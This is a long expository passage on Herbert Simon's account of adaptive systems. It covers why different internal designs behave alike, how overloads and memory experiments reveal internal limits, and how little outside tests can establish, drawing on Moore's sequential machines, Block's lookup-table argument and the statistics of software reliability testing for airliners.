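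Another of Weizenbaum's complaints is harder to answer. Simon's evidence came mostly from laboratory tasks in psychology: solving letter puzzles, attaining concepts, memorising, and holding items in short-term memory. Weizenbaum thought that a scientist who chooses his evidence this way never looks beyond his own presuppositions. Most of these tasks do favour Simon, because the experimenter has arranged the conditions that prediction from purpose requires: the experimenter sets the goal, the subject accepts it, and there is a right answer. When a person quarrels with a brother or gives up a career, an observer may not know the goal, and there may be no single best thing to do, so success with puzzles is weak evidence about such cases.

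### Rational analysis

John Anderson, a psychologist and Simon's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a research method he called rational analysis for predicting behaviour from purpose and surroundings. The investigator states the goal of some mental ability, describes the environment to which it is adapted, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, and works out the best behaviour. She then compares this prediction with experimental results and revises the analysis if they disagree.

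Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that forgetting is close to what a well-adapted memory should do. Searching memory takes time, so an item is worth retrieving only if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the benefit of having it, outweighs the time spent searching. A good memory would therefore make items easier to retrieve the more likely they are to be needed. To estimate that likelihood, they counted how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, among other sources. The chance that a word would recur fell with the time since its last appearance, steeply at first and then more slowly, following a power function. (If the chance varies as one over the square root of the time, for example, it halves whenever the time quadruples.) Forgetting in laboratory experiments follows a curve of the same general shape.

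This is an impressive result from counting words in a newspaper, but it is a match between the shapes of two curves, and many different mechanisms could produce forgetting of that shape. The method also lets an investigator explain away a failed prediction. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) write in *Computational Rationality* that when people don't do what they should, researchers usually either blame the limits of the mental mechanism or suppose that people are adapted to a different goal or environment from the one in the experiment. Supposing a different environment is sometimes correct, as with the white hare on brown ground, but an investigator who can choose the environment after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look rational. Anderson and Schooler avoided this by measuring the environment separately.

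Simon raised a more basic objection in a comment on rational analysis published in 1991. The best behaviour always depends on "side conditions", such as what the system can perceive, how much it can remember and how fast it can calculate. Studying the task will not reveal these conditions, so psychologists have to find them by experiment. Simon concluded that the science of an adaptive mind consists mainly of finding them rather than calculating the optimum. The letter puzzle supports him, because trying every combination is sensible for a computer but hopeless for a person.

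### Putting the limits into the calculation

Lewis and colleagues respond by making the side conditions part of the definition of rational behaviour. They borrow the idea of bounded optimality from Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who developed it for artificial intelligence. The investigator specifies a machine M, with its senses, its possible actions and the set of programs it can run. She also specifies an environment E and a utility U, which gives a score to every possible history of observations and actions. The prediction is that the machine behaves as the best of its own programs would make it behave:

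P* = the program P, among those M can run, with the highest expected value of U when M runs P in E

The investigator does this calculation, and the machine need not do anything similar. Resource-rational analysis, a closely related approach, also weighs the time and effort that thinking takes.

In the pricing example, suppose the manager can set prices only by adding a fixed sum to the unit cost, which is 20 half the time and 30 the other half. The sum that earns most on average is 37.5, which gives prices of 57.5 and 67.5. Someone who ignored this limit would predict prices of 60 and 65, and so would again expect a rise of 5 when the price actually rises by 10. The limit reduces the manager's earnings very little, from the 1,412.50 a perfect maximiser would earn on average to 1,406.25.

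An investigator could still invent limits to fit her results, so she needs to measure the limits separately. Signal detection theory, which Lewis and colleagues count among the early precedents of their approach, shows how. On each trial, a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present. His hearing is noisy, so the same tone sounds louder on some trials than on others. Suppose his impressions, on an arbitrary scale, average 0 without a tone and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. He can only choose a threshold and say "yes" when an impression exceeds it.

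If half the trials contain a tone, and missing a tone is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, a listener's best threshold is 0.5. The experimenter can work out how noisy his hearing is from his error rate at that threshold. She can then predict what he should do when only a quarter of the trials contain a tone. His best threshold rises by the natural logarithm of 3, to about 1.6, and he should report only 27 per cent of the tones. If she had considered only his purpose and surroundings, she would have expected him to report all of them.

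Experimenters have tested such predictions since the 1950s. Listeners move their thresholds in the predicted direction when tones become rarer or the rewards change, but usually not far enough. They may misjudge how rare the tones are, which would be another limit to add to the model, or they may dislike missing a tone more than the payments reflect, in which case the experimenter has the goal slightly wrong. They also have little to gain from doing better. A listener who moves his threshold only to 1.2 reports 42 per cent of the tones instead of the predicted 27, but loses less than one correct answer in a hundred trials.

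## Why do different internal designs behave alike, and when does the difference show?

Someone who predicts a system's behavior from its purpose can often ignore how it is built, because many different designs would behave the same way. Simon's simplest example is a counter. To count up to a thousand, a device needs at least a thousand different states, and it must stay in each one until a pulse moves it to the next. Any device that does this can be used as a counter, whatever it is made of.

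One counting device is a wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc. A full circle has 21,600 minutes, so the wheel has 1,080 notches, and a ratchet turns it one notch at a time. Another is a row of ten electrical switches. Each can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to represent every number from 0 to 1,023 in binary. Either device can count anything if something at its input turns each event into the right kind of pulse.

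The two counters are functionally equivalent up to 1,023. The next pulse turns all ten switches off, so the electrical counter shows zero, while the wheel goes on to 1,079 before it starts again. Someone who only counts to a thousand will never notice the difference. The original GPS signal numbers the weeks with ten binary digits, so its count went back to zero in August 1999 and again in April 2019. Some receivers then showed dates almost twenty years in the past.

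The counters also fail differently within their shared range. If the ratchet slips by a notch, the wheel's count is off by one, but if the switch that represents 512 fails to hold, a count of 700 becomes 188. The two counters are equivalent only for counts up to 1,023, and only while all their parts work.

### A spring and a circuit

The counters are alike only in passing through the same series of numbers. Simon's next pair, a damped spring and a damped circuit, can match at every instant. He mentions that they obey the same kind of equation but doesn't write it out. For a weight on a spring, with x as its distance from the resting position and each dash marking a rate of change over time, the equation is:

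m x″ + c x′ + k x = F

For a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in a loop, with q as the charge on the capacitor, it is:

L q″ + R q′ + (1/C) q = V

The terms correspond one to one.

| Weight on a spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Displacement x | Charge q |
| Velocity x′ | Current q′ |
| Mass m | Inductance L (the coil's resistance to changes in current) |
| Friction c | Resistance R |
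| Stiffness k | 1/C, where C is the capacitance |
| Outside force F | Applied voltage V |

A half-kilogram weight hangs from a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and friction resists its motion with 2 newtons for each metre per second of speed. Dividing the equation by the mass leaves 4 in front of x′ and 400 in front of x. A circuit with a coil of 1 henry, a resistance of 4 ohms and a capacitor of 2,500 microfarads gives the same two numbers. If someone pulls the weight down and lets go, or charges the capacitor and closes the loop, each system oscillates a little more than three times a second, and the oscillations halve in size about every third of a second. An engineer can therefore study the spring by experimenting with the circuit.

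The two systems behave alike only while the same equation describes both. A spring stretched too far stays stretched. A capacitor under too high a voltage breaks down and lets current through. The equation includes neither limit, so an engineer who knows only the equation can't tell when the systems will stop behaving alike.

Simon argued that different internal designs can behave alike because behaviour depends on how the parts are organised and on only a few properties of each part. He thought the digital computer was the best example. When it works properly, we can learn almost nothing about its hardware from its behaviour except that the parts are fast enough. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts without specifying what the parts were. In a simple scheme, three units answer the same yes-or-no question and a fourth reports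 the majority answer. If each of the three is wrong once in a hundred times, independently of the others, and the fourth never fails, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand. The calculation is the same for relays, transistors or nerve cells, but we have to examine the actual parts to learn their error rate and whether they fail independently. If the three units overheat together, for example, their errors are not independent and the result does not hold.

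Programmers depend on the same principle. Alex Groce, a computer scientist at Northern Arizona University, writes in a review of Simon's book that people could not produce large software systems unless they could consider each component by what it does for the rest, without regard to how it is built. For example, two sorting routines may both put any list in order. One inserts each item into its place among those already sorted, and needs about 250,000 comparisons for a thousand items. The other sorts small groups and merges them, and needs about 10,000. A user won't notice the difference with a list that short. For a million items, the first routine needs about 250 billion comparisons and the second about 20 million. At a billion comparisons a second, the first takes about four minutes and the second about a fiftieth of a second.

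### Insulation and feedback

A good design also makes many differences in the surroundings irrelevant. Simon lists three ways to do this: passive insulation, negative feedback and predictive adaptation. A house can combine all three. Thick walls slow the loss of heat. A thermostat measures the indoor temperature and turns on the heating when it falls, whatever the cause. A timer starts the heating an hour before the family gets up, because whoever set it expected the house to be cold by then.

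Feedback can make different machines behave alike. For example, two identical houses might each lose 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree of difference between inside and outside. One has a 10-kilowatt gas boiler and the other a 6-kilowatt electric heater, and both thermostats are set to 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, each house needs 4 kilowatts. The boiler runs 40 per cent of the time and the heater 67 per cent, but both houses stay at about 20 °C.

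At −10 °C outside, the electric heater has to run all the time. At −20 °C the house would need 8 kilowatts to stay at 20 °C, but the heater supplies only 6, which keeps the inside 30 degrees warmer than the outside. That house settles at 10 °C while the other is still at 20 °C. A visitor with a thermometer could detect the difference only in severe cold, but anyone who read the meters could tell the houses apart in autumn. The two systems are equivalent in the temperature they maintain but not in the fuel they use, so anyone who calls them functionally equivalent has to specify which outputs they mean.

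Feedback also hides a loss of capacity. If the electric heater loses a quarter of its power, the house still stays at 20 °C on a freezing day because the heater runs for longer. But it can now hold that temperature only down to −2.5 °C outside, instead of −10 °C.

### Two rooms and the wall between them

When the parts of a system are insulated from one another, an observer can also ignore much of what happens inside each part. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system "nearly decomposable" when its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. Each group behaves almost independently of the rest in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on totals or averages of what the others do.

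Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulating walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, after several hours those in the same room will have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After several days the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

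The smallest such building has two rooms of two cells each. Call the temperatures in the first room a₁ and a₂, and those in the second b₁ and b₂. Cells in the same room exchange heat at rate 1, and cells that face each other across the wall (a₁ and b₁, a₂ and b₂) exchange it at rate 0.01. The first cell then changes according to

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁)

and the other three follow the same pattern. Adding and subtracting the four equations gives three temperature differences, each of which decays at its own rate.

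| Temperature difference | Rate of decay |
|---|---|
| Between the rooms: (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂) | 0.02 |
| Within the rooms, added: (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) | 2 |
| Within the rooms, subtracted: (a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂) | 2.02 |

A difference with decay rate r shrinks to e^(−rt) of its original size after time t. After three time units, the differences within the rooms are down to about a quarter of one per cent, since e⁻⁶ is about 0.0025. The gap between the rooms has shrunk by only about 6 per cent, since e^(−0.06) is about 0.94. With some starting temperatures filled in, the building cools and warms like this:

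| Time | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 20.00 | 16.00 | 14.00 |
| 3 | 24.72 | 24.70 | 15.29 | 15.29 |
| 35 | 22.48 | 22.48 | 17.52 | 17.52 |
| 300 | 20.01 | 20.01 | 19.99 | 19.99 |

For the first three time units, someone studying the warm room can ignore the other one. She would predict that its cells settle at 25 degrees, and she would be wrong by 0.3 degrees. By time 35, the same prediction would be wrong by 2.5 degrees. From time 3 onwards, she can ignore which cell started out warmer and use one thermometer in each room, and by time 300 one thermometer is enough for the whole building.

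This is another reason why different internal designs can behave alike. If a builder had removed the partition from the warm room but left its contents and outer wall unchanged, someone measuring only the other room's average temperature would not have noticed. Simon thought science had depended on such separations. Chemists learned a lot about molecules before they had a theory of atoms, and engineers don't need the latest theory of elementary particles to build a safe bridge.

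In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed mathematically that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one simpler system, which has a single variable for each subsystem. This justified economists who studied part of an economy and ignored its weak links with the rest. The approximation becomes less accurate as the links get stronger. For systems that change at random, Courtois (1975) worked out in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* how the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on how firmly each group is connected internally. In the two-room building, raising the rate across the wall from 0.01 to 0.5 changes the three rates of decay to 1, 2 and 3. After one time unit, 37 per cent of the gap between the rooms and about a tenth of the differences within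 them remain, so the two processes overlap too much to treat separately.

Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems should be common, using the example of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of a thousand parts. Whenever the telephone rings, they must put down their work, and anything that isn't yet a stable unit falls to pieces. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of those into a watch. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand (2.3 million steps for each watch against roughly 1,170), which is still large enough to support the argument. The complex things that have time to evolve or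 grow are therefore mostly those built from stable units.

But the parable is more about how a watch gets made than how it runs. In a finished watch, one jammed gear stops the rest, whichever unit it came from. Simon acknowledged exceptions, noting that consumers are strongly linked with nearly every industry, so economists have to treat consumption separately. He also granted that we might largely fail to notice systems without this structure because we can't understand them. A later commentary, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections cutting across the hierarchy. Simon thought these connections matter less, which the commentary describes as a hope. An evaluator has to check whether that holds for each system, by measuring the links or looking at the design.

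### The overloaded bridge and the hurried motor

Designers can't always find an internal design that does everything the task requires. Simon remarks that "means for scratching diamonds" is an objective that becomes a design only when someone finds a hard enough material. When the internal design falls short, its properties "show through" in the system's behaviour.

Simon gives the example of a bridge, which in ordinary use is simply a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles. He writes that we learn the physical properties of its materials only when somebody overloads it. That is slightly too strong, since an engineer can work out the bridge's stiffness by measuring how far it sags under a normal lorry. But she may also need to know its strength, which she can't work out from the sag. Ordinary structural steel and high-strength steel are almost equally stiff, so two bridges with the same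 dimensions will sag by almost the same amount. The ordinary steel begins to deform permanently at a stress of around 250 megapascals, and the high-strength steel perhaps at 700. A load that produces a stress of 400 megapascals will therefore permanently bend the ordinary steel bridge but not the other.

If a bridge has carried 50 tonnes and collapses under 60, an outside observer can infer that some part could carry its share of the first load but not of the second, assuming that part hadn't weakened in between. She can't tell which part failed first until she examines the wreckage. She also doesn't learn how strong the remaining parts were, since those still sound when the first one failed might have given way at 61 tonnes or at 600.

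Simon's other example comes from a 1919 patent for a motor controller, fitted to a planing machine. The motor drives a bed back and forth, and each time the bed reaches the end of its travel, a projection on it pushes a lever that reverses the motor. The operator sets the distance between the projections. In normal work, an observer can predict when the bed will reverse from that distance and the bed's speed. But a motor can't reverse instantly, so if a job requires faster reversals than the motor can manage, the timing depends on the motor as well as on the task.

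The shortest time in which a motor can reverse is about 2Jω/T, where ω is its speed, T is its turning force, and J is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down the motor and its load. A motor with J = 0.5, ω = 100 and T = 100, in standard units, takes one second. A motor with twice the inertia and twice the turning force takes the same time. An observer who sees both motors fail to reverse in half a second and take one second instead learns the ratio of J to T, but can't tell the motors apart.

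She can tell the two motors apart with a different test, in which she attaches a flywheel that adds 0.5 to the inertia. The first motor then takes two seconds and the second only one and a half. From each overload she learns about whatever set the limit in that test. She also learns that everything else was good enough up to that point, but not how much better than that it was, and she learns nothing about features the test never strained. She still doesn't know the colour of the insulation, the quality of the switches or how the motor behaves when hot.

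### What memory experiments revealed

Simon applied this reasoning to people. In the experiments he reviewed, he repeatedly found the same two limits: how long it takes to store something in long-term memory and how much a person can hold in short-term memory.

The evidence on storage time goes back to experiments that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. He taught himself lists of nonsense syllables and recorded both the repetitions and the time he needed. Simon calculates that Ebbinghaus took about ten to twelve seconds per syllable. In the 1930s, American students learned similar lists from a rotating drum that showed one syllable at a time, and took ten to fifteen seconds for each. When the drum ran twice as fast, they needed about twice as many turns, so the total time hardly changed. Psychologists who counted only repetitions had therefore missed that the learning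 time per syllable stayed roughly constant.

Students learned unrelated one-syllable words in about a third of the time they needed for the least meaningful syllables. Simon and Edward Feigenbaum explained this with EPAM, a computer program that simulates how people learn such lists. EPAM measures material in "chunks", the largest units that a person already knows, so QUV is three chunks and CAT is one. Storing a chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, QUV would take 24 seconds, rather longer than the times Simon reports for nonsense syllables, and elsewhere in the same chapter he uses a figure of five seconds per chunk. But he claimed only that the time per chunk was constant to within about a factor of two.

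An experiment by McLean and Gregg shows chunks forming. People learned 24 letters of the alphabet in a scrambled order. Some saw the letters one at a time, and others saw three, four, six or eight on each card. Those who saw groups of any size learned the list in about half the time taken by those who saw single letters. When reciting the list, especially backwards, they paused between short runs of letters. These runs mostly matched the groups on the cards or parts of them. People left to themselves preferred runs of three or four.

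Simon began his account of short-term memory with a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who put the limit at about seven items. People can usually repeat seven digits immediately after hearing them, and sometimes ten. If they have to do almost any other task first, they remember about two. Waugh and Norman found that people reliably remembered only the first two items after an interruption, but also remembered some of the others. Simon showed that this fitted his account if people moved about one chunk into long-term memory every five seconds while the list continued. His account also explains how de Groot's chess masters could rebuild a position after a few seconds. Storing 24 pieces separately would take two minutes at five seconds each, but a master can store a castled king and its usual defenders as a single chunk.

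Memory limits also affect problem solving. In the card experiments on concept learning, eight properties with two values each give sixteen simple concepts. Each card rules out about half of those that remain, so the best strategy should take about four cards. People did worse, partly because they had no time to store what they had learned and partly because nobody had taught them the strategy. A failure that training can remove isn't evidence of a fixed property of the mind. Simon predicted that trained people could follow the best strategy without paper if they had twenty or thirty seconds for each card, though he hadn't run the experiment. Similarly, he thought most of the trouble people had with the more laborious methods of solving letter puzzles came from forgetting which digits they had already tried.

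Two limits don't explain everything. Donald Dansereau timed people multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers in their heads. The arithmetic and the storing of intermediate results took up only about half the time. People seemed to use much of the rest to find the stored numbers again and put them back in position. The time people take can reveal something about their internal design even when they get the right answer, so Simon's principle has to cover delays and extra effort as well as failure.

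Later work has changed the numbers. By 1996 Simon had replaced seven items with the amount a person can rehearse in about two seconds. This change fitted experiments by Alan Baddeley and colleagues in the 1970s, in which people remembered fewer long words than short ones. Simon had also cut the storage time to a second or two for experts who have a suitable pattern in memory. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people could neither rehearse nor group the items, and put the limit at about four chunks. Other researchers doubt that there is a fixed number, because people remember each item less precisely as more are added.

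Memory for pictures has been harder for Simon's theory to explain. In an earlier experiment by Roger Shepard, people recognised photographs they had seen for about six seconds each. Simon thought his theory could predict this, since they needed to store only enough to tell one picture from another. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They could then pick out the object they had seen from a very similar one nearly nine times in ten, which suggests that they had stored much more detail in less time.

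Simon was right that short-term memory is severely limited, and that grouping items into familiar units helps people get round the limit. But psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. A fixed number of slots, traces that fade without rehearsal, and a shared supply of some mental resource would each make people forget part of a long list. To decide among these explanations, an experimenter has to find conditions in which each would make memory fail differently, as with the flywheel and the two motors.

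### Do success and breakdown need different explanations?

If behaviour reveals a system's internal design mainly when something goes wrong, perhaps success and breakdown need different kinds of explanation. Michael Polanyi (1968) gives one basis for this view in *Life's Irreducible Structure*, where he argues that a machine follows two sets of principles. The laws of physics and chemistry govern its materials, and its design harnesses those laws by imposing a structure on the materials. Chemistry can describe the glass of a test tube and whatever reacts inside it, but its laws don't determine the tube's shape.

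In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that a machine's operating principles explain how it succeeds but not why it fails. When a machine fails, it isn't working according to those principles, so we need physical and chemical causes to explain the failure. For example, a watchmaker explains a working watch by what the spring and gears are for, but a stopped one by a crack in the metal. Like Kroes and Meijers after him, Polanyi held that we can't call the watch a failure in terms of physics alone. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reads Polanyi as holding that each higher level of organisation makes new kinds of success and failure possible.

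The American philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar division but treats it as a choice of method. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he describes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer. A player can predict from the machine's purpose, by working out the best move and expecting the machine to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Someone who knows the program can take the design stance and work out what the machine will do if every part functions as intended. The physical stance is to calculate from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would take an enormous amount of work for a game of chess. Dennett thinks people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause. For example, a player who sees that the computer is unplugged can predict, without thinking about chess, that it won't move.

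Dennett thought someone with unlimited patience could predict every move from physics, though she would miss a pattern that any chess player can see. Polanyi thought something was missing from physics itself. One objection is that the shape of a test tube is a physical fact like any other, and a physicist who includes it in the calculation can predict what happens inside. Polanyi could accept this and still say that the laws of physics don't determine the shape. The two sides then seem to disagree mainly about whether "physics" means the laws alone or the laws together with the arrangement of matter. Simon is closer to Dennett. He wrote that someone can believe everything reduces to its parts in principle and still study complex systems as wholes because the calculation is too hard.

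The ten-switch counter is a problem for any simple rule that explaining a breakdown requires physics. When it returns to zero at pulse 1,024, every switch has worked correctly. Relays and transistors would fail at the same pulse, because ten binary digits can't represent a number above 1,023. Similarly, a technician who opened a satellite receiver in April 2019 to find out why it showed the wrong year could have tested every component without finding a fault. The bridge's failure, however, depends on the strength of its steel. Both explanations identify the property that set the limit, which was the arrangement of the parts in the counter and the material in the bridge.

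## How much can tests from the outside establish?

The designers of the first time-sharing computers had to build them and watch them to find out how they would perform. Simon allowed that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary. "In fact it didn't," he wrote, and he knew no expert on the systems who had a specific idea of how it could have.

A trial with real users can predict a computer's response time better than exact knowledge of the machine, because response time also depends on demand. Suppose requests arrive at random and each takes the computer an average of one second. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait for an answer is 1/(1 − ρ) seconds, where ρ is the fraction of the time that the computer is busy. If it is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait is 5 seconds. If users send 19 per cent more requests than the designer expected, it is busy 95 per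 cent of the time and the average wait is 20 seconds. A designer who knew the machine perfectly but slightly underestimated demand in this way would predict only a quarter of the actual wait, while an afternoon's trial with real users would have given roughly the right figure.

Simon says much the same about programs that play games or prove theorems. Even when such a program is fairly simple, its programmers know too little about the problems it will be given to calculate how well it will do, so they have to run it. But a trial covers only the cases tested, and the testers need some reason to believe the system will do as well on the rest.

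### A lamp that works a thousand times

Suppose a lamp with a single on/off button responds correctly to the first 1,000 presses and then jams. It passes every test of 1,000 presses or fewer. A test of 2,000 presses would catch the fault, but it would miss the same fault in a lamp that jams after 10,000.

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved a general version of this in 1956. His "sequential machine" has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends only on its current state. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in a further one. So a finite experiment alone cannot identify the machine being tested.

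He also showed that testing a machine can destroy the information the tester wants. For example, a box might have a lamp and two buttons. In state A, the left button lights the lamp for good, and in state C, the right button does. Pressing the wrong button in either state puts the box in state B, where neither button does anything. A tester who presses the left button and sees no light knows that the box did not start in state A. But the box is now in state B either way, so she can never find out whether it started in B or C. If she had two identical boxes in the same state, she could find out by pressing a different button on each.

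A tester can establish much more if she knows a limit on the number of states. The jamming lamp needs 1,001 states because it has to count from 0 to 1,000. Suppose she knows that a lamp has no more states than that, and it responds correctly to 1,001 presses. Counting the start, she has observed it 1,002 times, so it must have been in the same state at least twice. After the second time, it can only repeat what it did after the first. Since the light was correct both times, the test establishes that the lamp will keep alternating forever.

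Tsun Chow, also at Bell Laboratories, published a method in 1978 that does this for machines with many inputs. The tester starts from a design with n states and assumes the product has at most m states, behaves deterministically, and can be reset reliably. She takes the product through every transition in the design. After each one, she tries every sequence of up to m − n further inputs, then applies a few inputs that tell the design's states apart. If the product gives the right outputs throughout, it will match the design for input sequences of any length.

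A complete test can take too long to run. Each extra state that the product might have multiplies the number of test sequences by roughly the number of inputs, so with ten buttons and six possible extra states, the test is about a million times longer. Even with one button, a device with 64 binary memory cells can have 2⁶⁴ states, and a complete test at a billion presses a second would take about 585 years.

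The limit on the number of states is also a fact about the inside. Moore's result implies that no finite test from the outside can establish it, so someone has to count the memory cells or trust the maker. For a physical lamp, they also have to decide what counts as a state, because the contacts in its switch wear a little with every press.

### Answers from a table

Ned Block, an American philosopher, asked in 1981 whether outward behaviour could ever prove intelligence. He had in mind a test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person or machine. Block imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. At each turn, their machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the messages exchanged so far, and types the next line. It would do as well as a person for that hour, but Block thought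 it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

Nobody could build Block's machine, but a smaller one illustrates the same point. A device that multiplies whole numbers from 0 to 999 could store the answers to all one million pairs, or it could use the method children learn at school. If a tester tries every pair and finds no mistakes, she has established that the device gives the right answer for every pair in that range, whichever method it uses. A shopkeeper who never multiplies larger numbers doesn't need to know anything else about the device.

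The test does not show that the device works out its answers, which is the kind of inference Block's argument rules out. It also doesn't show what the device would do with four-digit numbers, which depends on its method. The method also matters when the tester tries only some of the pairs. One entry in a table can be wrong while all the others are right, but a mistake in the school method, such as forgetting to carry, would spoil many answers and show up quickly. So a tester who tries 1,000 pairs and trusts the other 999,000 is relying partly on an assumption about how the device works.

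Sometimes a very rough fact about the inside is enough to rule out a lookup table. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives the example of adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A complete table of the sums would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a device the size of a suitcase keeps giving the right sum for numbers that a tester picks at random, she can tell from its answers and its size that it cannot be looking them all up, though she still doesn't know what method it uses.

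### What a clean record is worth

A tester who can't try every case can test a sample. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when np is 3. So after n trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

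If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100. With 3,000 such trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, which is not true of the jamming lamp. After 1,000 correct presses, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the chance of failure, but the next press is certain to fail because the lamp counts presses and jams on the 1,001st. The trials must also be representative. Each kind of situation must come up in testing about as often as it will in service, and the system must not behave differently because someone is testing it.

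### A billion hours

The rule makes some common requirements impossible to check by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the most frequently quoted one is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for civil airliners. They don't think this is excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flew for thirty years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

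To support a claim that a machine fails at most once per billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines running side by side about 342 years.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that if a system just met this target, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

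The calculation is less discouraging for a system that seldom has to act. If testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the time they need depends on how often the system receives an input in service:

| Inputs received in service | Expected time to first failure on test |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
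| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are optimistic. A system that receives few inputs usually does more work on each, and someone has to check whether every answer is right. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and a tester can't change that. But other systems may be easier to test. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

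Programmers also repair the faults that testing reveals, so it might be possible to predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. The first program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at the start and on fewer than one in a thousand after several repairs. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even for the most favourable of the six programs, it would take about 45,000 years.

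Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Testers of one military system increased total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

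They also calculate that, if someone knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. To be much more confident than this, one has to start with strong evidence from outside the test.

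A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a company's methods have produced twenty successes in twenty systems, and we knew nothing about the methods beforehand, the next system has a 21 in 22 chance of meeting the target and almost a 5 per cent chance of missing it. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding a long test without failures improves these odds, but not dramatically.

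Another hope was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, as in the earlier example of three units and a majority. That calculation assumed that the units fail independently, but experiments found that separately written programs often fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 per cent of inputs. If they fail independently, both will fail on 0.01 per cent of inputs. But if all the failures fall among the hardest 2 per cent of inputs, where each version has a 50 per cent chance of failing, both will fail on 0.5 per cent of inputs, fifty times as often.

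Extremely reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large breakdown in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in daily use. Testers usually can't get that much evidence before a system goes into service, when someone has to decide whether to allow its use.

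### Looking at the code

Aircraft regulators ask for more than tests from the outside. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, does not require developers to demonstrate a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from how the software was developed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* includes a passage explaining that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers must instead show that they wrote down the software's requirements, reviewed the code against them, and tested each one. They must also measure how much of the code those tests ran.

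For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take a rule for the spoilers, the panels on a wing that destroy lift after landing. Suppose they should open if the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the pilot has either pulled a lever or selected reverse thrust. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

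| Test | Weight on wheels | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

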